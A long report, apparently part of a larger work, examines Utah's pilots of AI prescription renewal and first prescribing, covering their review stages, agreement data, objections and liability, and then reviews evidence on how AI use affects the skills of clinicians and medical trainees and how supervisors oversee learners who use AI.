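Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians. The AI may not change a dose or start a new drug. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the price of a renewal as $4, but Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* lists renewals as currently free.

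The signed list has 192 drugs, many of them for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injections. Some entries are odd for a service that renews drugs for at least 30 days, such as ketorolac, a painkiller whose US label limits tablets to five days. Ketorolac also comes as eye drops, and the list does not specify the form. It should, because the list is supposed to be a main safeguard.

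The evidence available before Doctronic's launch came from a different task. The company's own researchers had compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits and found that the top diagnosis matched in 81% and the treatment plan in 99.2%. These data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). But diagnosing a sore throat is quite different from deciding whether a heart drug is still safe after two years. Unlike IDx-DR, which first had to pass a trial of the task it would perform, Doctronic started the work in order to run the trial.

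### Three stages of review

Utah's prescribing pilots start with a doctor approving every prescription and end with a doctor checking a sample. The pilots differ in how many cases each stage covers.

Legion Health, which Utah approved after Doctronic, renews only psychiatric maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists benzodiazepines and antipsychotics among the excluded drugs. The AI must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

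In October 2026, Utah added pilots that go beyond prescription renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the most novel one, in which an app from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults. The AI chooses among preapproved treatment pathways using photographs of the face and answers to clinical questions. It does not prescribe tablets or treat severe acne.

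| | A doctor approves each prescription first | A doctor reviews each one afterward | After that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | A random sample each month |
| Nolla, first acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, reviewed daily | A sample each week |

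For the first 100 patients in the acne pilot, a doctor must approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI issues the prescription and a doctor reviews it afterward. After that, most patients will get a prescription that no doctor reviews. Conflicting reports each describe part of this plan. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) said that doctors must still review every case, while other coverage called the prescriptions autonomous.

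Accounts of Doctronic's stages differ too. The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients overall, but Nonalgorithmic and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* report 250 in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says 10% of cases are sampled in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of every case. The office's director can amend the protocol in writing, which may explain the differences. The drug list has nine classes, so counting by class would mean 2,250 approvals before the whole list left the first phase, and the AI could start acting alone on one class while another was still under full review.

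If a drug does harm slowly, reviewing the prescription the day after the AI issues it can work nearly as well as reviewing it beforehand, because someone can still call the patient. Next-day review is much worse than prior review when the drug is a blood thinner and the patient has started bleeding. Under Utah's own draft law of November 24, neither kind of later check counts as meaningful review, so in every stage after the table's first, the AI acts autonomously and is audited afterward.

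Legion's AI passes only if doctors agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. The Doctronic agreement lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no figure. Even with Legion's pass marks, a few hundred cases without a serious error cannot rule out a rate of serious error that would matter at scale. A strict pass mark can also put pressure on reviewers, particularly if the company employs them, because each disagreement they record delays the product.

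In the two other pilots announced in October, August AI will authorize routine refills and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. Neither pilot had started when ASCO AI in Oncology described them. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state was also bringing in outside evaluators. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on to the state's experiment.

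### What the renewals have shown so far

Doctronic, the best-known example of autonomous prescribing in the United States, still had a doctor approving every renewal about seven months after its launch, as part of its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The original 12-month agreement ended in October but could be extended once, for up to a year. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as running in mid-November, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

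In May, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate.

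For every 1,000 requests that reached a decision, those percentages work out as follows:

| | Per 1,000 requests |
| --- | --- |
| AI recommends renewal | 720 |
| First doctor wants more information | about 65 |
| Neither doctor finds the renewal appropriate | about 22 |
| AI escalates to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor thinks the escalation was overly cautious | about 87 |

Doctronic's public claim of 97% agreement is generous, because the company asked for a second opinion when the first doctor disagreed with the AI but apparently not when the first doctor agreed. The second opinion could therefore only raise the score. The 91% figure is fairer to compare with Legion's pass marks. Both figures would fall short of those marks, although Legion might count agreement differently.

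Doctors who worked for Doctronic made these judgments from the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement cannot rule out problems that the AI missed. The escalation results are more reassuring because overcaution is the safer error, and the office called it "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. Before it does, someone should check how many of the 87 patients actually needed a doctor.

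Later figures, covering January through September, come from the company's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER obtained and published on October 22. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 refill requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. These figures are hard to reconcile with a 72% approval rate unless most requests ended before the AI reached a clinical decision, perhaps because the drug was not on the list or the patient gave up partway. If so, the service helps far fewer than 72% of the people who try it.

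The low numbers also make it unlikely that the AI system had gained more independence for much of the drug list by then. If the state requires 250 completed renewals in each drug class, fewer than 600 renewals could have moved at most two of the nine classes past the first phase.

In 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern, which would be about 2% of 600 renewals. Where a doctor approved each case first, the review should have stopped these prescriptions. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month alone at the same rate, about 20 such prescriptions would go out each month, and a 10% sample would contain about two of them.

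Doctronic reports no adverse events. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office's status page from about three months into the pilot, also lists no serious safety incidents. The company rated the cases where its doctors and the AI disagreed as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly limit the danger to typical users.

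All of this depends heavily on what Doctronic reports. The agreement requires the company to pass on harm "of which Participant becomes aware," but a patient who is hospitalized in another city may never tell the chatbot. The state has begun an independent review. Nonalgorithmic reports that the state is using 10 volunteer clinicians and no official auditor.

### Rules cannot act on missing data

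The best objection to the pilot is that the AI may lack information it needs, which would be a problem even if its reasoning were perfect. In JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. They note that public materials do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes.

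The state's own analysis, the office's May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), largely agrees. It describes the Surescripts data as a fill record, which shows what was dispensed, and a full patient record as a clinical narrative. For example, a hospital may have stopped a drug last month although the old prescription still looks active in the dispensing data. If the patient does not mention this, the AI has no information that would trigger its escalation rule. The full record might also show falling kidney function, a new pregnancy or low blood pressure. A pharmacist could easily supply some of this information. A source quoted in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's AI cannot.

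The office replies that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A covering doctor working through a queue may approve refills without looking closely at recent results, and telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal family doctor. The office also concedes that the reply has limits, since changes over time matter most in the long-term conditions that Doctronic handles.

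It considered three options: require access to the patient's record or a free telehealth visit, recommend them and ask patients who decline why they did, or change nothing. It chose the second, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a requirement might exclude them. But someone with no previous doctor could still have qualified through the free visit, so the requirement would have excluded only people who refused the visit and whose records the company could not get. It would mainly have required some time from Doctronic's doctors, which seems reasonable for knowing more about the patient.

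The office's own proposals undercut another of its arguments, that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. It wanted current laboratory values on file before the AI renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. Nonalgorithmic adds that patients need blood tests to safely use two other drugs on the list, levothyroxine (for the thyroid) and sacubitril-valsartan (for heart failure).

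### The demand to suspend the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the program's immediate suspension in a letter dated April 20. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its members argued that every refill requires reassessing the patient, who may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, their history or situation has often changed.

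The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They added that the program was already operating at the standard of care because a doctor was approving every renewal. That is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it does not justify the later phases the board feared, in which a doctor no longer approves each renewal.

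The state invited the board to review the pilot's data and later set up a joint working group with it. Perrone reported in July that the five people overseeing the program were AI specialists and none was a doctor. Medical advice before the launch does not make up for having no doctor among them, because the hard decisions come later, such as whether 13 disputed renewals are a reason to stop the pilot.

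In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomy without independently validated evidence. It wants evaluators to look for clinically significant problems the AI missed, refills it wrongly denied and worse results among underserved patients. These checks are demanding, but the first phase is a good time to do them because a doctor can still stop a bad renewal.

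Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that in such designs humans review the AI's work only from time to time rather than continuously. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) called the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards, but she worries about scope creep, in which a vendor changes a tool after its approval without the same scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add some injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss.

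*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) criticizes letting companies define their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator that these are adequate, then deploy and promise to study the results later. Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, compares this to American medicine before national training standards, when doctors' preparation varied widely. He would license AI much as states license doctors, with common tests of competence and continued monitoring. He also doubts that Utah had the authority to allow AI prescribing without the FDA, whose device rules a sandbox cannot waive. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raises the same question about Nolla, whose software analyzes photographs.

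A full license seems too much for a system that is only allowed to renew listed drugs at an unchanged dose, and a national scheme could take many years. Bressman's point about benchmarks is harder to answer, because Legion has a pass mark and Doctronic has none, although both renew antidepressants in the same state.

### The case for letting it continue

Supporters of AI prescription renewals point first to patients who run out of their medicine. Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and the policy memorandum describes waits of weeks or months for new patients. Without an AI renewal, someone who has run out of blood pressure tablets may have to go without them. The office cites estimates linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year.

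Those deaths have many causes, including cost, side effects and forgetting, and easier renewal addresses only some of them. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, in which he includes being unable to afford the drug. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval if the patient is taking the drug and the pharmacy has it on file. The pilot therefore adds a benefit for patients who need more than an emergency refill or whose pharmacy will not provide one.

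Early in the pilot, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about help in several languages and at any hour. It had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Measuring outcomes later makes sense for safety, but the state could then grant autonomy before knowing whether patients benefit much from it. It would be useful to measure how many users had run out of their medicine or were about to.

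First prescriptions for acne may be safer than some of Doctronic's renewals, even though no doctor has diagnosed the patient beforehand. Most mistakes with a cream cause irritation or delay, while renewing the wrong heart drug can kill. The exceptions need firm rules, since some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy and a photograph might show something more serious than acne. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, but this does not measure how patients fared.

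### Who answers for a wrong renewal

When a doctor renews a drug by mistake, the patient knows whom to hold responsible. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of Jaiswal and colleagues' argument, an automated renewal involves five parties: the company that built the AI, a doctor it hired who checked only earlier requests, the state office, the pharmacy, and the patient, who agreed to the company's terms.

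Suppose a hospital stops a patient's diuretic because her potassium is dangerously low. She misunderstands the discharge instructions and asks an AI system to renew the prescription, without mentioning her hospital stay. The prescription is still listed as active, so the system renews it, and she collapses at home.

If a renewal harms a patient, the developer can argue that she gave incomplete answers. The physician whose name is on the prescription may never have seen her case, and the agreement protects physicians from licensing action merely for being the named prescriber. The state agency only suspended its rules, and Doctronic has promised to cover claims against the agency. The pharmacist received what looked like a valid renewal, although it was labeled as coming from an AI. Responsibility is then left with the patient, who was relying on the system to ask the right questions.

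Patients keep their right to sue because the agreement does not waive anyone's legal remedies, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its AI. But according to the policy memorandum, the company's terms said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Nearly four months later, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that a physician–patient relationship exists. A state that waives its rules for a company is in a strong position to insist on better terms before the pilot starts.

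Proving the case could also be difficult. The agreement excuses Doctronic's AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, but it requires the company to log every decision point. The evidence should therefore exist, but the company holds it. Privacy law, which the state did not waive, may still give patients access to some of it. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not worked out who is responsible, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

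The maker of IDx-DR accepted liability for its system's diagnoses and carried malpractice insurance. Utah could require the same of any company whose AI prescribes without a doctor's approval, and could also require it to give patients a copy of the decision log if they ask. Companies might object that these requirements would make a $4 prescription renewal unprofitable. But if insurers would charge so much to cover the AI's errors that renewals would lose money, the state should know that before it lets the AI prescribe alone.

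## What AI does to the skills of learners and clinicians

A clinician who reviews an AI's work has to know enough medicine to notice when it is wrong. Most of today's supervisors gained that knowledge without AI. They could lose some of it by using AI every day, and their students might never acquire it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians in a US survey published in June feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

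### How skills fade or fail to form

In their short Lancet article *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, Berzin and Topol (2025) distinguish deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a clinician once had, usually because the clinician practises it less. A doctor who once interpreted every heart tracing from scratch may now begin with the software's interpretation. Clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* feared that doctors given ready-made diagnoses would "stop practising interpretation."

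Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work during training. *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports an example from Simar Bajaj, a medical student at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins. Trainees asked to list possible diagnoses used to struggle, produce an incomplete list and learn, sometimes with embarrassment, from what they had missed. Now they can ask OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, and get a nearly perfect list. This removes the effort of recall, which is much of what helps people retain knowledge. Bajaj and Sakran think doctors who have forgotten how to reason may be able to relearn the skill, but those who never learned it may be unable to acquire it later.

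*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali et al., 2025) describes a related problem, "upskilling inhibition." Trainees improve by handling harder and harder cases under supervision, and they miss that experience if AI keeps supplying the answers.

Mis-skilling means learning an error or a bad habit from AI output. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, three inexperienced residents diagnosed children's X-rays alone and then with AI. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. AI increased the number of correct diagnoses overall, but a resident who abandons a correct reading learns to distrust sound judgment unless somebody later explains what the X-ray showed. This mis-skilling happens because residents get less feedback on their own judgment when they use AI,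 as any feedback usually concerns the final answer.

Seniority does not fully protect against any of this. As *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out, expertise varies within one clinician's practice. A cardiologist with 30 years' experience may be close to a beginner when a patient has an unusual rash.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the large bowel. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000. In late 2021, the centers introduced an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare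 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and in the three months after.

They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

| Period | AI during the examination | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
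| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the centers had AI | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

In examinations done without AI, adenoma detection fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), or about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking polyps.

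The study was observational, and all four centers introduced AI, so there was no center without AI to compare them with. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors find fewer adenomas when they hurry, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took.

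The patients examined without AI were also younger in the later group, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. Detection still fell after adjustment for age, but the adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, and this would tend to raise detection. Regression to the mean may also explain the fall, since the centers with the highest initial rates had the largest falls.

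Detection with AI switched on gives another reason for doubt. It was 25.3%, no better than before the centers had AI, although randomized trials had found that such systems raise it by about 8 percentage points. Busier clinics or younger patients could explain this, since either would lower detection with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had themselves become worse through using it, which would mean that AI mostly made up for a loss it had caused.

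The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, the adenomas that matter most for preventing cancer, did not change. In a letter that shares the study's main title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have reallocated their skills, watching each frame less closely but taking more care to expose the whole bowel lining. That is possible, but the study did not measure it. In their published reply, Budzyń and two coauthors called their work hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

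### Later studies did not find the same loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. Among seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterward. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did no better or worse after using AI than before.

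Pedersen and colleagues found neither deskilling nor lasting learning, but they could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. About 17 months passed between the first and last phases, long enough that gains from ordinary practice could have hidden some harm caused by AI.

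Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that the study excluded beginners and that the AI's developers were on the research team.

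A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), offers a more worrying interpretation. Doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and the letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are among the hardest growths to overlook, so a difference that large could also mean that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI.

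Together, these studies fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of knowledge. In three months, a clinician with decades of experience is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like, but could get used to waiting for a marker on the screen. That lapse is still bad for a patient who comes in when the system is down. Longer use could do more damage. Lenharo describes accountants who lost their automated software after relying on it for over a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

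### What learners keep when the AI is gone

Most trials with medical students measure how well they perform while using AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three written cases. Those who could use ChatGPT-4o named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who had only traditional resources. The ChatGPT group also did better than ChatGPT alone, so they were probably doing more than copying its answers. But the researchers did not retest the students without the chatbot, so the trial does not show whether they learned any rheumatology.

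People can perform a task well without learning from it, and the clearest examples are from programming. Lenharo describes a trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task with or without an AI assistant and then took a quiz on it. Those who had used AI scored 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code, which is close to what a supervisor of AI has to do.

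*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarizes randomized trials, including one with 69 beginning coders aged 10 to 17. AI improved performance during training by 1.67 standard deviations, a very large gain, but made no detectable difference on a test without it immediately afterward. A week later, the students who had trained with AI had at most a slight advantage. In another trial, students with AI attempted fewer practice questions but did about as well as the others on an exam without it. A teacher could find that encouraging, because the students learned about as much from less practice, or disappointing, because such a capable tool didn't help them learn more.

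Few medical trials test retention, and those that do are small. Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, had 41 final-year students work through 18 trauma scenarios on video, with or without ChatGPT-4o mini, and gave them a quiz four weeks later. Confidence rose in both groups, so the increase doesn't show whether AI helped. The students worked in teams of four to six, so there were at most ten teams, and a trial that small would detect only a very large difference in what they remembered.

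One session with a chatbot is also a poor model of residency. A more useful trial would have residents work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them without it on new cases, once at the end and again some months later. Until someone runs such a trial, never-skilling in medicine is a plausible prediction with good support from other fields but very little direct evidence. It still seems a bigger worry than deskilling, because a resident who never learned a skill has no earlier performance to compare against, so people may not notice the gap.

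### Do novices follow wrong advice more often?

The physician Rachael Bedard writes in *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026) that she is confident she has mastered what doctors do, but less confident about keeping up with the facts. AI helps her with the facts, but she worries that it may be harming trainees, who have not yet mastered the skills she already has.

Imaging studies support her worry. In the mammography experiment from *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong AI suggestions hurt inexperienced radiologists far more than very experienced ones, though experience gave only partial protection.

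Colonoscopy doctors describe a similar difference. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 of them in Canada. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, while mid-career doctors had learned which ones to ignore. Most late-career doctors had stopped using the AI because its false alarms distracted them, so they avoid its errors but also get no help from it. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish a pattern by career stage, and Barkun and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

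In Norway, only the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. The people who could benefit most from good advice therefore also seem the most likely to be misled by bad advice, which makes it hard to decide when trainees should use AI.

The evidence on diagnosis from written cases is weaker. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 students who had not yet begun clinical training either correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* adds that the test had 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Misleading explanations made the students significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly help. Beginners may be unable to tell a sound explanation from a merely fluent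 one, which could explain both results.

But Teng and colleagues tested no experienced doctors, and faulty advice also misled the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. The written-case trials therefore show that novices are vulnerable to faulty advice, but not that they are more vulnerable than experienced doctors.

AI may also make learners more confident without making them better. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, and their confidence usually rose. No group did a second reading without AI, so some of these changes may come from looking twice. A resident who becomes more confident in a wrong answer is less likely to ask for help.

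### The case for letting some skills go

AI can also teach. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) describes a pilot in which junior radiologists learned to recognize cleft lips and palates on fetal scans. Over four rounds of training and exams, one group that trained with AI detected 68–72% of the clefts in a fixed set of cases, compared with 55–63% for a group with traditional training. The exams partly tested memory because they reused the same cases, and they covered one narrow visual task, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect from never-skilling. Some of the clinicians interviewed about heart tracings likewise thought juniors could learn from software that highlights the abnormal part. Learners still do some of the work when an AI shows them where to look, or has them answer first before giving its own answer.

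Medicine has given up skills before. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying about how younger colleagues who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications. "They don't know how to open the abdomen," he said. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it.

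This is one surgeon's recollection, and "many" implies that some patients still need the old operation. A hospital can treat them by keeping a few surgeons who know how to do it. Supervising AI is different because the hospital relies on every reviewing clinician to notice errors, and a clinician who misses one has no reason to call an expert.

Some skills may stop mattering. If every colonoscopy uses AI, patients should care about how well their doctor detects adenomas with it, rather than without it. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received an AI system and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. A small loss of unaided skill could be acceptable in exchange for that gain, provided the AI is nearly always available. It is less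 clear how much the gain helps patients, since many of the extra adenomas are tiny and, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomized trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

Administrative skills are easier to give up. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* lists documentation, billing and scheduling among the tasks AI could help automate. Few patients would mind if doctors became less skilled at billing. Documentation is a harder case because many doctors work out what they think while writing the assessment.

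### Skills a supervisor still needs

The skills worth protecting in clinicians who supervise AI are recognizing when they need to look something up and knowing what to do in an emergency, when there is no time to look it up. They do not have to match the AI at everything. If they cannot recall the dose of a rare drug, for example, they can look it up.

| Skill | Why the supervisor needs it | Evidence that it is fading |
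| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking a history and examining the patient | The AI may be missing the deciding fact | Unaided histories leave out more warning symptoms than they used to |
| Forming an independent first judgment | Agreement means little if the clinician started from the AI's answer | First answers recorded before seeing the AI's become less accurate |
| Knowing what a complete plan contains | An omission leaves nothing on the screen to notice | Reviewers catch fewer planted omissions |
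| Understanding how a disease causes its symptoms | A fluent diagnosis may be physically implausible | Reviewers accept planted explanations that could not be true |
| Taking over when the AI fails | Systems go down, and some patients cannot wait | Results get worse on days without AI |

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* argues that students should understand disease mechanisms. AI is already good at matching symptom patterns to diagnoses, so students gain less from memorizing those patterns and more from knowing why a diagnosis would or would not explain the findings. Learning about AI in general is not a substitute for being able to check a particular output against the evidence and one's own reasoning. *AI In Dental Education* distinguishes the two and considers the ability to check outputs the most direct protection against never-skilling and mis-skilling.

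Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with AI and without it separately. A combined figure could rise even while unaided performance fell. An editorial that Calafiore describes warns of this for trainees in particular, because AI could hide their lack of skill until they have to work without it.

These audits need many cases. Reliably detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22% takes about 800 colonoscopies without AI in each period, while the Polish doctors averaged about 76 each across both periods. A department can therefore monitor its doctors as a group but can seldom tell whether one of them is getting worse. It also needs figures from a similar department that has not introduced AI, to distinguish lost skill from other causes such as a heavier workload. Residents have no earlier record, so the department has to compare their work on cases without AI with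 that of previous classes at the same stage of training.

If clinicians' unaided performance falls, the department can have them work without AI for a few weeks and then measure it again. A quick recovery would suggest that they had stopped paying attention, while a slow one would suggest that they had lost the skill.

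## Supervising students and residents who use AI with patients

Medical students and residents are not yet qualified to judge an AI's answer alone. Students have no license, and residents are still training to work unsupervised. The decision is usually made by an attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, who hears the learner's summary and may never see the AI's output. The attending therefore has to supervise both the AI's work and the learner's use of it.

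### How an error gets past two people

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for possible diagnoses and presents its list as their own. The list sounds carefully reasoned, so the attending assumes the student checked each diagnosis against the patient. The student assumes the attending will catch any mistakes, so neither of them checks the list.

Suppose an AI makes a harmful mistake in 50 of 1,000 hypothetical cases. If the student catches 40% of those mistakes and the attending catches 80% of the rest, 6 get through. If the student passes everything on and the attending catches only half, because the student seems to have checked already, 25 get through. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model.

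The attending also gets a false picture of the student's ability. Entrustment, the decision about how much independence to give a learner for a task, depends heavily on how the learner presents patients. A student who reads out a good AI-generated list may get more independence than they can handle. The current patient may do well, and the harm comes months later, when the student is a resident covering a ward at night.

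Residents can also use AI to avoid asking for help, since consulting a chatbot at three in the morning is easier than waking an attending. *Postgraduate General Practice Training Under Early Clinical Responsibility* argues that AI cannot supervise trainees because supervision requires contextual judgment, ethical responsibility and legal accountability. The argument about judgment may weaken as models improve, but a chatbot still can't come to the bedside or be held accountable for the decision.

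### How learners use AI now

*Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements* (Kotzki, Massonnet Turner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 388 students at a French university, more than half of them in nursing. Of the 388, 52.6% had used generative AI during placements, mostly to look things up. About 38% of these users had used it to draft documents for patients or prepare conversations with them. Among users, 23.5% had at least once entered information that identified a patient, and 47.1% had entered real medical content that they believed was anonymous.

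Only 8.5% of invited students responded, including 3.1% of invited medical students, so the survey may overrepresent students who are interested in AI. *Perceptions and Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Students*, a survey in Ontario, may have the same bias. Over half of its respondents used generative AI at least weekly. In clinical settings, they used it for medical knowledge and to list possible diagnoses, the task in which a supervisor most needs to know whether the reasoning is the student's own.

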